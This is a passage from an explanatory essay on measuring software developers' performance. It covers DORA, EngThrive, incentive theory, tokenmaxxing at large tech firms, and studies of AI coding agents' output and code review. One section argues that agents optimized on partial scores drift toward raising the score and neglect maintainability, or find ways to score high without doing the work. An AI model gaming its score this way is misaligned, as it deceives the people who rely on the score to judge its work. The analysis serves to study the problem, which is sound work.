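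Microsoft's EngThrive is the most ambitious of the three. It measures speed mainly as the time from when planning of an idea begins until customers have the result. The June habits at the online shop wouldn't improve this figure, because holding back a commit doesn't change when planning began. EngThrive measures ease of work by estimating how much of developers' time is left for creating something new. It also counts "bad developer days", on which interruptions, broken builds or other obstacles pass a set threshold. By this definition, 52% of developer-days at Microsoft were bad.

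Houck and colleagues show how using several measures can prevent a mistake caused by relying on one. During the burnout crisis of 2020, one Microsoft organization gave all its developers two unplanned days off. Pull requests dropped on those days, but developers made up the difference within 14 days, and burnout stayed lower for 14 weeks. A manager who looked only at that week's pull requests would have considered the days off a failure.

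EngThrive's main measure of how often things go wrong is less convincing. It divides the number of pull requests by the number of incidents, so a higher score is better. If each deployment at the online shop had one pull request and the shop recorded three incidents each month, its score would rise from 4 in May to 10 in June with no fewer incidents. AI could also raise the score by increasing the number of pull requests. A team that goes from 100 pull requests and five incidents to 200 pull requests and eight incidents improves from 20 to 25, although its customers face three more incidents.

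Houck and colleagues warn that more pull requests don't necessarily mean more value, yet they count pull requests when judging one of their own successes. An organization of about 4,000 developers gave new hires a trivial change to make, purely to improve a metric of how soon new hires submit their first change. Those new hires submitted 23% more pull requests in their first year than a control group. They may well have learned the team's tools sooner, as interviews suggested, but the figure doesn't show that they did better work.

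| Framework | What it adds to DORA's measures | How it measures quality | What it costs in simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPACE | Satisfaction, communication and other dimensions | Each company decides | No standard list to compare |
| DX Core 4 | Developers' experience and business impact | Mainly the change fail rate | An index that the vendor owns |
| EngThrive | Time from idea to customer, time for new work, bad days | Pull requests per incident and time to contain incidents | Data from dozens of systems, plus surveys |

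A board can learn DORA's five measures in ten minutes. EngThrive needs a data platform that joins code, builds, calendars and incident records, and each business has to define what counts as a bad day. Microsoft can do this, but a company with 30 developers probably can't, though Houck and colleagues suggest it could start with a survey and one or two metrics per dimension. With more measures, somebody also has to decide what to do when one improves and another gets worse, which takes more knowledge of the work than reading a single number.

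### Where code quality comes in

None of these frameworks has a standard measure of code quality based on the code itself. The change fail rate and the incident measures reflect mistakes that cause trouble in production, usually soon after a release. The file of card details that the 300-line fix leaves behind would not affect any of these measures until somebody found it.

Tangled code slows developers down, but DORA's lead time starts at the commit, so it leaves out the time they spend understanding the code beforehand. A developer who spends a week working out how the 300 lines fit together, then commits a small change and deploys it the next day, has a lead time of one day. EngThrive's time from idea to customer would include that week, but it would also include every delay in planning and approval, so a manager couldn't easily tell that the code had slowed the work.

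DORA's researchers measure code quality separately from the five delivery measures, by asking survey respondents to rate the code of the main application they work on. In 2025, 59% of respondents also thought that AI had improved the quality of their code, and 10% thought AI had made it worse. This seems to conflict with the rise in instability. Both could be true if AI improves the average change but developers now release more changes than their tests and reviewers can handle. The developers could also be wrong about the code, since much of AI's poor work looks right at first.

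A manager who can't read code could still learn something from such ratings, because they come from people who work in the code every day. Asking developers takes little effort, but their answers are reliable only if they have no reason to inflate them. Beck's story about survey scores at Facebook shows how quickly they can gain one once a manager's standing depends on the result.

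## What happens when pay or promotion depends on a measure

At Facebook, survey scores became unreliable once a manager's standing depended on them. But a measure can change how people work even without a reward. *Goals and Performance in Computer Programming* (Weinberg and Schulman, 1974) showed this with an experiment in which five teams wrote the same program, each with a different goal.

### Five teams and five goals

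Each team had one of five goals: to use the least computer memory, produce the most readable output, write the most readable code, use the fewest statements or finish in the fewest hours. Weinberg and Schulman then ranked every team on all five, with 1 as the best. Bold type marks each team's rank on its own goal.

| The team's goal | Memory | Readable output | Readable code | Fewest statements | Fewest hours |
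|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least memory | **1** | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Readable output | 5 | **1** | 1 | 5 | 2 (tie) |
| Readable code | 3 | 2 | **2** | 3 | 4 |
| Fewest statements | 2 | 5 | 3 | **1** | 2 (tie) |
| Fewest hours | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | **1** |

Four of the five teams came first on their own goal, and the fifth came second. If the rankings had been random and independent, a result at least that good would happen about once in 520 tries.

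The team that aimed to finish quickly wrote the least readable code and came fourth on memory use and program length. A company that looked only at delivery dates would have rated it the best. The team that aimed for readable code never came last on any measure, though it took more hours than all but one of the other teams.

Each goal had only one team, so we can't tell how much of the pattern came from the people on each team. The ranks also don't show how far behind the last team was, and nobody had to maintain these programs. Still, the experiment suggests that programmers can write readable code if somebody asks for it. An executive who can't recognize readable code is less likely to ask for it and more likely to ask for speed.

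### A bonus for half of the job

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom explain what happens when an employer rewards one part of a job and can't measure another. One of their examples is paying teachers according to students' test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expect teachers to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests don't cover. Both could be right, because a bonus affects how people divide their attention as well as how hard they work.

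A simple version for software has a developer who puts effort x into new features and effort y into keeping the code maintainable. The company can count features but can't measure maintainability, so it pays a bonus b for each unit of x. The developer chooses x and y to make this as large as possible:

(1 + b)x + y − (x² + y²)/2 − xy/2

Even without a bonus, the developer gets one unit of satisfaction from each unit of either kind of work. The squared terms are the strain of effort, which grows faster as the developer does more. The last term means that work on features makes work on maintainability more tiring, and vice versa.

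The developer keeps adding effort of each kind until one more unit costs as much as it brings in:

1 + b = x + y/2
1 = y + x/2

Solving these two equations gives x = (2 + 4b)/3 and y = (2 − 2b)/3, for bonuses up to 1. If a unit of maintainability is worth three times as much to the company as a unit of features, the value of the work is x + 3y.

| Bonus b | Features x | Maintainability y | Total effort | Value to the company |
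|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The developer works 50% harder and measured output triples, but the company gets 25% less value, even before it pays the bonus. A manager who sees only features and long hours would think the bonus had worked.

Whether the bonus raises the value of the work depends on how much maintainability is worth. Each extra unit of features displaces half a unit of maintainability. If maintainability is worth k times as much as features, the company gains 1 and loses k/2, so the bonus raises the total value when k is below 2 and lowers it when k is above 2. k might be close to zero for a prototype that a small company is testing and will throw away in a month, but it could be much more than 3 for a bank's payment system.

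Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive the bonus that leaves the employer and the worker best off in total. With the numbers above, their formula becomes:

b = (1 − k/2) / (1 + 0.75rσ²)

Here r is how much the developer dislikes risk and σ² is the variance of the random error in the feature count. If k is 1 and the count is exact, the best bonus is 0.5. If rσ² is 1 instead, the best bonus drops to about 0.29, because the developer would need extra pay for an income that depends partly on luck. When k is 3 and the count is exact, the formula gives −0.5, which would mean fining developers for features. If developers can avoid the fine by hiding some of their work, the best bonus may be zero, even though the company can count features perfectly.

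This explains something that had puzzled economists, which is why so many employers pay fixed salaries when they have good measures of output. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that contracts for remodeling a home rarely reward finishing on time, although delays are common and unpleasant. Such clauses are common in commercial construction, where the work is more standardized and buyers can specify and check its quality. A homeowner who paid for speed might lose the builder's attention to detail. (They mention another possible reason, which is that homeowners often change the design halfway through, and this would cancel a deadline.)

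The theory assumes that people do some good work for a fixed wage. If they did none of this work without a bonus, a bonus for features could not displace it. So the theory fits a company with conscientious developers better than one where nobody does more than the manager checks.

People can also raise a measure without doing any additional useful work. In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, tried to improve their own performance rating by giving students the answers to a statewide test. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that wasteful manipulation gives an employer the same reason to weaken the reward as a noisy measure does.

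### Measuring to inform and measuring to motivate

The employer in this theory knows how workers will respond and chooses the best contract, so it would never keep a bonus that did more harm than good, but real companies sometimes do. In *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* (1996), based on his doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, Robert Austin went beyond the theory to explain how measurement goes wrong.

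The effects of a measure depend heavily on how managers intend to use it. *The Intended Uses of Performance Measurement in Organizations*, an extract from Austin's book, distinguishes motivational measurement, which is supposed to make people work harder toward the organization's goals, from informational measurement, which managers value mainly for what they learn from it. The same number can serve either purpose. The online shop's count of open bugs is informational if the shop uses it to decide whether to release on Friday, but bug counts become motivational if the shop pays developers for each bug they close.

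Tying pay to a measure can make it less useful for planning. According to a Microsoft developer blog (2010), the number of bugs is roughly proportional to the remaining work, as long as the mix of easy and hard bugs isn't biased. This depends on programmers promising not to manipulate the count and managers promising not to misinterpret it. A bonus for each closed bug would give programmers a reason to break their promise. They would close the easy bugs first, and perhaps report one problem as three. Fifty open bugs might then mean much more work than 50 open bugs did a month earlier, so the count would no longer be a reliable guide to how much work remains.

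Developers also have to believe that an informational measure will stay informational. That is hard to promise, because a manager who has seen everyone's bug counts can't easily forget them when choosing whom to promote. Reporting only group figures makes the promise more believable, but those figures are less useful for finding out who needs help.

Austin's model has a manager, an employee and a customer who needs several kinds of effort in the right mix. The chapter *Three Ways of Supervising the Agent* describes the manager's options. With no supervision, the manager measures nothing and pays a flat rate. With full supervision, the manager observes every kind of effort that matters and can reward the right mix. With partial supervision, the manager observes only some kinds.

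Partial supervision can be worse than either of the other two. An employee who works for a flat rate and cares about the customer will put some effort into everything. Rewarding the measured part of the work draws effort away from the rest, and a customer who needs both parts can end up with less.

The developer with the feature bonus can illustrate this. (The numbers are not Austin's.) Suppose features and maintainability are each worthless without the other, so the value to the customer is x times y instead of x + 3y.

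| Bonus b | Features x | Maintainability y | Value to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |

The first small bonus helps. A manager who notices the improvement has reason to raise the bonus, and measured output keeps rising while the value to the customer falls to zero. The measure fails here only after a period of success, although Goodhart's law is often told as if a measure failed as soon as it became a target. To know when to stop raising the bonus, the manager would have to see y, which a manager with an expertise gap can't do.

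### When paying for results works

Rewarding measured results sometimes works. Edward Lazear's *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000) describes how Safelite, an American company that replaces car windshields, switched from hourly wages to pay per windshield. Output per worker rose by 44%. About half of the increase came from the same people working faster, and much of the rest came from the company hiring and keeping faster workers.

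Installers could have worked faster by working carelessly. But a badly fitted windshield tends to leak or break soon, the company could trace it to the installer, and the installer had to replace it without extra pay. Careless work therefore lost installers time, even though the company didn't count quality. This rule would be much harder to apply to the developer who wrote the 300-line fix for the shop's double charge, because someone else will probably have to deal with the tangled code.

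Ownership can also protect the unmeasured part of a job. Holmstrom and Milgrom compare fast-food restaurants owned by chains such as McDonald's with restaurants franchised to independent owners. Franchisees pay the chain at most 10% of sales and keep the rest, whereas managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no bonus for sales or profit. Franchisees can have such strong incentives because they also own much of the restaurant's future value, which they would lose if they let the place run down. Salaried managers don't own that value, so a large sales bonus might lead them to neglect it.

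Evidence from electronics companies fits this explanation. Many of them employed their own salespeople in some districts and used independent representatives in others. The best predictor of an employed sales force was how hard it seemed to measure each person's sales. However, this evidence doesn't show which arrangement worked better.

A software supplier usually has worse incentives than a franchisee or a salaried manager. Brazil's government, for example, pays suppliers by the function point, which gives them a strong incentive to deliver functions, but the government owns the code and has to deal with any later problems. A contract that made the same supplier maintain the system for five years at a fixed price would bring its incentives closer to a franchisee's. This would work less well if the supplier expected to go out of business or renegotiate before the five years ended.

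### The trouble with a supervisor's opinion

A company that stops using measures still has to decide whom to promote, and it will usually ask a supervisor. In principle, a supervisor who reads code can reward the 17-line fix over the 300-line one, which a count of closed bugs can't do, but supervisors have their own biases.

Prendergast and Topel (1996) note in *Favoritism in Organizations* that firms rarely have objective measures of what an employee contributes, so supervisors can reward the people they like. Besides producing undeserved bonuses, this favoritism may put people in jobs that suit them badly. The company can't simply take the decision away from supervisors, because supervisors want authority over their staff. A director who can't read code has no way to tell whether a team lead is recommending the better developer or a friend.

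According to an earlier version of the paper (1993), firms are likely to respond to favoritism by making pay depend less on performance, even for workers who don't mind risk. They are also likely to hand out rewards through bureaucratic procedures, even though everybody knows these sometimes produce the wrong result, and they may attach wages to jobs instead of people. Checking supervisors' decisions directly can create "yes men", among other drawbacks.

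Supervisors can give biased ratings without favoring anyone. Many rate nearly everyone highly, which researchers call leniency, or give nearly everyone similar ratings, which they call centrality. In *Experience, Performance, and Earnings* (1980), Medoff and Abraham studied ratings of managers and professionals at large companies. At one company, about 95% of these employees received one of the top two ratings on a four-point scale.

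Some supervisors are more lenient than others, so a developer with a generous lead can score higher than a better one on the next team. If every supervisor added the same amount, the order would stay the same and leniency would do limited harm. Centrality does more damage, because it removes the differences the company wanted to measure. Each supervisor has an understandable motive, since a low rating leads to an unpleasant conversation and a high one usually causes them no trouble.

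So a company can choose between a measure that leaves out part of the work and a judgment that may cover all of it but can be biased. Both theories lead to similar advice, to keep the link between pay and performance weak, but neither establishes whether the measure or the judgment is worse. If the raters can't judge the work, the company gets biased ratings that don't cover any more of it, and a partial measure may well be better.

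### When a partial measure still helps

Rewarding a partial measure is safest when the measured and unmeasured work don't compete. Some kinds of work even help each other. Automated tests may make it easier for a developer both to add features and to tidy up code, since they quickly show when a change has broken something. In the developer's formula, this would turn −xy/2 into +xy/2. Raising the bonus for features from 0 to 0.5 would then increase features from 2 to 2.67 and maintainability from 2 to 2.33, even though the company rewards only features.

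If the measured and unmeasured parts of a job do compete, the company can protect the unmeasured part in another way. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that factories that pay per piece often also check quality carefully. The equivalent in software is a reviewer with the time and authority to reject bad code. The riskiest combination is a bonus for finished features and reviewers who only skim the code, because the bonus pushes people to cut corners and nobody notices when they do. Reviewers who are also paid for features will want to get back to writing their own.

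Another option is to split the job. In their model, an employer should put the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, and give stronger incentives to the person whose work is easy to measure. A company might pay a contractor for each old report they move to a new system, and give a salaried engineer responsibility for the system's design. But most maintainability comes from how someone writes a feature, so responsibility for it can't always be a separate job.

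Companies can also restrict what people do instead of paying them more. Holmstrom and Milgrom expect employers to use such rules most where performance is hard to measure. A rule against copying the payment routine would have prevented much of the 300-line fix without putting a price on maintainability, though someone with expertise has to write the rule and keep it up to date.

*Getting What You Measure*, an article in Communications of the ACM on common mistakes with software metrics, describes metrics as powerful tools for steering people and discusses how many a project needs. Adding a measure helps if it covers what the first one missed. In Austin's terms, each such measure brings partial supervision closer to full supervision. But adding deployment frequency to a count of finished features would cover almost nothing new, since a careless developer can do well on both.

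The timing of rewards matters most for promotions. A developer who builds quickly and carelessly can be promoted twice before the technical debt slows anyone down. Waiting longer before rewarding people would help, but a good developer might leave in the meantime.

### From employees to coding agents

Companies can optimize a coding agent against a measure in two main ways. The developer of the underlying model can use reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A customer can have the agent try a task many times and keep the attempt with the best score. Neither involves paying the agent, so we can't simply apply a theory about bonuses.

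The gap between the score and the value of the work carries over to AI agents. If the score covers features but not maintainability, training favors producing features. Weinberg and Schulman's result may carry over more directly than the bonus model, because their teams changed how they worked when given a goal, and people also give agents goals. A customer who asks an agent only for a quick fix shouldn't expect the most readable one.

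Competition between tasks partly applies to AI agents too. An agent doesn't get tired, so the cost of effort in the developer's formula needs a different interpretation. But an agent has limited time and can process only so much text, so work on maintainability can use up resources that would otherwise raise the score. A customer can relax those limits by paying for more computing, which is easier than persuading a tired developer to work late. However, the extra resources don't help with maintainability if the agent uses them to raise the score as well.

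The largest difference is in what happens without a reward. The human developer in the model got satisfaction from maintainable code, which is why a fixed wage produced some. If we remove that satisfaction and keep only the score, the formula becomes:

bx − (x² + y²)/2 − xy/2

Now the best choice of y is zero for any positive b. This is too pessimistic for real agents, because a model has already learned some good habits from human code before anyone trains it on a particular score. At first, these habits play a role similar to professional pride. But training on features alone does nothing to preserve them, and it may weaken them wherever they lower the score.

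When a measure covers only part of a job, the standard remedy for people is to pay a fixed wage and rely on their conscientiousness. This isn't possible with reinforcement learning, which needs some kind of score. The nearest equivalent is to train less on the partial score, or to stop training while the agent's work is still improving by a better standard. Somebody has to apply that better standard from time to time to know when to stop.

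Part of the reason for a weak bonus was that people dislike an income that depends on luck. That reason doesn't apply to an agent, which has no income, but errors in the score still matter when a company optimizes hard for it. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at a task, and the score of each is its true quality plus a random error that varies as much as quality does. If both follow a normal distribution, the highest-scoring attempt will score about 3.5 standard deviations of quality above average, but only half of that will reflect true quality. Choosing by score still helps a good deal in this case, but it would help much less if a few attempts had found a way to get a very high score without doing the work.

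Austin's distinction between informational and motivational measures may be easier to maintain with agents than with people. Employees have to trust a promise that nobody will use a measure against them, whereas a company can keep a measure of its agents' work out of training, so that training can't teach an agent to raise it. But if the company repeatedly chooses the version of the agent that scores best on the measure, the measure in effect becomes motivational again.

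## Counting AI use and AI-written code inside companies

A company that gives its engineers coding agents still has to judge the engineers. In 2025 and 2026, several large technology companies began to measure how much each person used AI. The usual measure is token spend, the amount of text that a person's AI tools process, counted in tokens of about four characters. Providers charge by the token, so companies get the count with their bill.

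Token spend is easy to read and compare, but it measures only what goes into the work. An engineer whose agent builds something useless can use as many tokens as a colleague who ships a new payment system.

### Leaderboards and minimums

In April 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that a Meta employee had built a leaderboard of the company's heaviest AI users. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that the leaderboard tracked more than 85,000 people, listed the top 250 and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". Employees used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user accounted for about 281 billion, roughly 400 times the average. At $5 per million tokens, that would have cost Meta more than $1.4 million. Some people kept agents running for hours to raise their totals, a habit known as tokenmaxxing.

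The leaderboard disappeared two days after the story came out. Meta said the employee had taken it down voluntarily. But people had reasons to look like heavy users even without a leaderboard, because Meta had told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026 and had introduced bonuses of 200% or more for top performers. Agarwal and colleagues note that Meta told engineers in September that it would not use token counts to evaluate their impact.

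Gergely Orosz reports in *The Pulse* that engineers at Meta told him people near the top of the leaderboard produced throwaway work. One long-serving engineer suspected that Meta didn't mind, because records of employees working with AI could help train its next coding model. If that guess is right, the leaderboard served its purpose.

In May, the Financial Times reported that some Amazon employees ran an internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb an unofficial employee leaderboard called KiroRank (described in Roytburg, 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*). Amazon had said that token counts would not affect performance reviews, but several employees believed that managers looked at them anyway. Amazon closed the leaderboard the same month, and a senior executive wrote to staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI" (HR Brew, *Amazon cautions employees against tokenmaxxing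 as companies grapple with growing AI costs*).

An engineer at Salesforce told Orosz that the company expected people to spend at least $100 a month on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor, two AI coding tools. A small program on their computers showed their own spending, and a web page showed everyone else's. Some engineers asked an agent to build products that had nothing to do with their jobs. Others looked up what their colleagues had spent and aimed to spend slightly more. If everyone aims 10% above last month's average, spending more than triples in a year, even if nobody needs more AI.

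A Microsoft engineer described similar tricks to Orosz, such as asking an agent questions that the documentation already answered and having it build prototypes to throw away. The engineer, who was fairly new, wanted to avoid looking like someone who used too little AI, not to top a ranking. Microsoft has since limited how much its engineers can spend on AI and told them that maximizing usage is not the goal, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’*.

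Heavy use can be expensive even if nobody is inflating the numbers. Agarwal and colleagues report that Uber spent its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months. Uber's chief operating officer said the link between token spend and shipped features "is not there yet".

Padded AI usage could also mislead people outside these companies. Technology firms are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers because they expect demand for AI to grow. Tom's Hardware's *Big tech has a tokenmaxxing habit* asks how reliable the demand figures are if some of the usage is for show.

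### Experts wanted this number too

Lack of programming knowledge doesn't explain these counts very well. An employee built Meta's leaderboard. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was five to ten times as productive. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that process tokens, wanted an engineer paid $500,000 a year to use at least $250,000 worth of them. Some of Microsoft's most senior engineers ranked in the top five on its leaderboard, although people at their level had generally written little code in the past.

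Easy access to the data is a better explanation, since the provider's bill already contains the count. Many executives also cared more about changing how people worked than about evaluating the work. Gil Luria, a technology analyst, told Roytburg that most people won't try something new without an incentive.

Another kind of expertise gap may have existed, because even excellent programmers didn't yet know what working well with agents looked like. Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, writes that any definition of good practice would probably look outdated within a year. In Ouchi's terms, the companies didn't know the right steps, and the results took a long time to appear. Ouchi would have expected them to rely on shared professional norms, but these take years to form.

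### Five weeks of tokens and commits

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether token spend reflects output at JetBrains, which makes tools for programmers. JetBrains records every exchange between its engineers and their coding agents. The researchers matched these records with the code that 404 engineers committed over five weeks in summer 2026. JetBrains had set no spending target, so engineers had little reason to inflate their usage.

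The main comparison was between different weeks of the same engineer's work. This keeps a skilled engineer who both commits a lot and uses a lot of AI from creating a misleading link between the two. The result was roughly:

commits ∝ tokens^0.13

If an engineer's token use doubles, commits rise by a factor of 2^0.13, or about 10%, with an uncertainty range of 2% to 25%. For ten times the tokens, the formula gives about 35% more commits.

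The researchers also sorted the weeks into five groups by number of commits. Within each group, a week at the 90th percentile of token spend used between 39 and 240 times as many tokens as a week at the 10th. So a manager who knew only how many tokens an engineer had used could infer very little about how much code that engineer had committed.

Differences between engineers accounted for 79% of the variation in weekly token use. Four measures of activity, including commits and lines changed, predicted 38% of the differences between engineers but only 13% of the changes from week to week. An engineer's role and team didn't help predict token use for people who were not in the data used to fit the model.

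These figures are associations. Engineers chose when to use agents, so the figures don't show that giving an engineer twice the tokens would produce 10% more commits. Someone might use agents heavily in a week spent on a terrible bug and commit almost nothing, which would make agents look less useful than they are. The same person might run more agents and commit more in a week of easy features, which would make agents look more useful than they are. Comparing people with themselves removes differences in skill, but not differences in the work from week to week. A company could better estimate the causal effect by giving randomly chosen engineers larger token budgets in randomly chosen weeks.

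Commits are also a rough measure of work. When Agarwal and colleagues used lines changed to correct for this, the link between output and token spend was stronger but still far from proportional.

Many of the remaining tokens are probably not waste. In 89% of their evaluations of the two main agents, technical employees said they had used the agent that week for something besides coding, such as research or planning. But wrong or poor output was the most common complaint about lost time. AI use can also take up other people's time. More than half of respondents (55%) had handled material from colleagues that they suspected came from AI, and they spent an average of 1.6 hours a week on it.

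The token count also depends on the technology. Agents resend much of the earlier conversation with every request, so the median request at JetBrains sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received. In weeks when engineers used a newly released model, they used about 45% more tokens for the same number of commits. An engineer could therefore rise in a ranking just by switching models or keeping one long conversation open.

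Some companies that sell measurement tools try to fix this by dividing token cost by finished work and calling the result a return on investment. But engineers can look more efficient on this ratio just because they had a busy week. In a week with twice an engineer's usual commits, token use was only about 1.2 times as high, so tokens per commit fell by 40%. The ratio was also unreliable for finding engineers who consistently used the most tokens per commit. Of the 34 engineers with the highest ratios in odd weeks, only 17 were still in that group in even weeks.

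### A target of twice as many pull requests

Companies can also set output targets and let people work out how to use AI to reach them. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per person within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

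Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company's own measure, which counts merged requests and includes engineers who produced none, rose by a factor of 2.31. By either measure, the company reached its target in the tenth month.

To estimate how much of this came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using it, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. The announcement itself had little effect, but output rose by about 12% when a developer adopted AI, and the gain reached about 46% as use accumulated.

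The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once in early 2026. Better models, automated reviewers or something unrelated to AI may have caused it. The researchers conclude that AI multiplied output by between about 1.5 and 2.09. Two stricter methods gave gains of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods underestimate a gain that grows over time. As at JetBrains, people chose how much AI to use, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

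Spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. The spending per pull request therefore rose from less than $2 to about $19. But $19 is little compared with the cost of an engineer's time, so the company may have got good value if the extra pull requests were useful.

Hao He and colleagues found no sign that developers were splitting one change into several, the obvious way to game this target. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the share of very small ones fell. Features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests overall. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain.

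This is fairly good evidence against splitting, but larger pull requests may not contain more useful work. By this check, the 300-line fix for the online shop's double charge would look like more real work than the 17-line one. An agent that writes long code can make a count of pull requests look reliable while making the code worse.

The researchers found the clearest downside in code review. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The table applies the shares they report to 100 pull requests from before the mandate and the corresponding 310 or so from after it.

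| | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more code, but the number of changes merged without human review rose about ninefold. A program probably checked many of these, since the share of changes with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Most of the additional human reviews were approvals without a comment. The company had rewarded writing code but had not counted reviewing, which is the kind of imbalance Holmstrom and Milgrom warned about in their model.

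Quality did not fall on the measures the researchers could check. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. But like the change fail rate, these measures mostly count mistakes that somebody notices quickly. DORA's surveys also linked AI adoption to more unstable releases, which is another reason for caution.

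The company was also an unusually good place to try this because it didn't limit spending on AI tools and had many new codebases. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but in older ones the estimate was 12% and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### More code, but not much more software

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) covers a much larger group of companies and measures more than code. It uses records from 718 customers of Jellyfish, which sells engineering dashboards. The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes at early adopters with changes at firms that adopted later or not at all.

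AI assistants, which suggest code as people type, raised code output only a little. Coding agents increased lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. But the effect on finished work, measured by the tasks and projects that firms marked as complete, was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Chen and Stratton's estimates for agents rule out an increase in finished work of more than 12%.

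The extra code seems to have stalled in review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

Suppose the online shop's developers write 40 pull requests a week and have time to review 45. With agents, they write 52, or 30% more, but they can merge only 45, an increase of 12.5%. The review queue then grows by seven requests a week. A manager who counts opened requests would see a gain more than twice as large as the one customers get. Buying more agents would lengthen the queue without increasing the number of requests merged.

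The company with the mandate overcame the same shortage of reviewers by relying more on automated review. This may help explain why its count of merged requests doubled while output at the firms Chen and Stratton studied barely changed. The figures from these firms don't show whether the greater use of automated review was worthwhile, because they don't measure how well the code holds up over several years.

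The number of completed tasks is also an imperfect measure of output, because a firm that used agents to take on bigger tasks might complete the same number and still accomplish more. Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer, and found no sign that tasks were getting longer. Their results cover whole firms, including employees who never used the tools, so they are weaker evidence of what an enthusiastic user could achieve.

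MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a similar pattern found by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. AI tools raised developers' coding activity by as much as 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and the number of releases by 30%. More apps reached popular app stores, but downloads and user reviews did not rise to match. The gain was smaller for measures closer to what customers receive and use, so a company can report a much larger benefit by measuring coding activity.

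### Usage counts as an early signal

Usage counts may still be useful while a company is learning to work with agents. Terkowitz, a vice president and engineer at Amazon, told its software engineers in October 2026 that counts of tokens and code changes are "deeply flawed". But the outcomes that matter can be slow to appear and are hard to separate from other trends. Terkowitz writes that in the meantime, Amazon has found that these counts correlate well with the outputs it cares about.

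Results at the company with the mandate provide some support for this. Its heaviest AI users roughly tripled their output, average users gained 5% to 26%, and light users gained nothing. Much of the benefit came only after months of use, so a manager watching output alone could have concluded too early that the tools weren't working. However, high productivity may also lead to heavy use, since someone with a lot to build has more to give an agent.

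At JetBrains, the connection was weaker. Over the five weeks, an engineer at the 90th percentile of token use used 71 times as many tokens as one at the 10th, and the study's comparison between engineers suggests that this goes with about 60% more commits. That is a real difference, but it doesn't justify ranking engineers by token spend.

A usage count is better evidence of whether people use agents at all, but the result depends on how much use a company requires before it counts someone as a user. When the programmer Steve Yegge called AI adoption at Google shallow, Google answered that 40,000 people there used agents every week, and Yegge proposed a threshold of four million tokens a day. Both sides could be right, because many people may use agents a little while a few use them heavily. At JetBrains, the heaviest third of users accounted for 79% of all tokens. Agarwal and colleagues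 suggest reporting the share of engineers who use agents on most working days. People could fake that too, but asking one pointless question a day costs far less than running an agent all night.

Shopify has perhaps the best record with these counts. It built a token leaderboard in 2025, when many developers hadn't yet tried the tools much, and later renamed it a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, asks the top spenders what they are working on. Shopify also cuts off access when someone's daily spending suddenly jumps, which has caught agents running out of control and exposed bugs in its systems. (This account comes from Thawar, who runs the program.)

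Amazon now recommends something similar. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Terkowitz encourages managers to ask why people near the 10th percentile use so little AI, and whether those near the 90th produce correspondingly more. An engineer who finds that AI doesn't help should report it as "a finding, not a failing". In both companies, managers use the count to decide whom to talk to, and then have to judge the work themselves. A manager without the expertise to judge it could have the same conversation and still not be able to tell whether someone is working on an ambitious project or spending money on AI to look busy.

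The Miami Herald praises another Amazon measure, "normalized deployments", which counts code that ships. Shipped code is closer to what customers get. But unless the normalization corrects for it, teams can raise the count by splitting their changes, as the online shop did in June.

### What companies tell investors and the public

Executives also use counts of AI-written code to show outsiders how much their companies have changed. According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Daily code contributions per engineer in the third quarter were more than 45 times the 2024 level.

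Companies can face legal penalties for false statements in such filings, so the figures are probably correct as Anthropic defines them. They are good evidence that its engineers no longer type most of their code. It is harder to say what else they show, because that depends heavily on the definitions.

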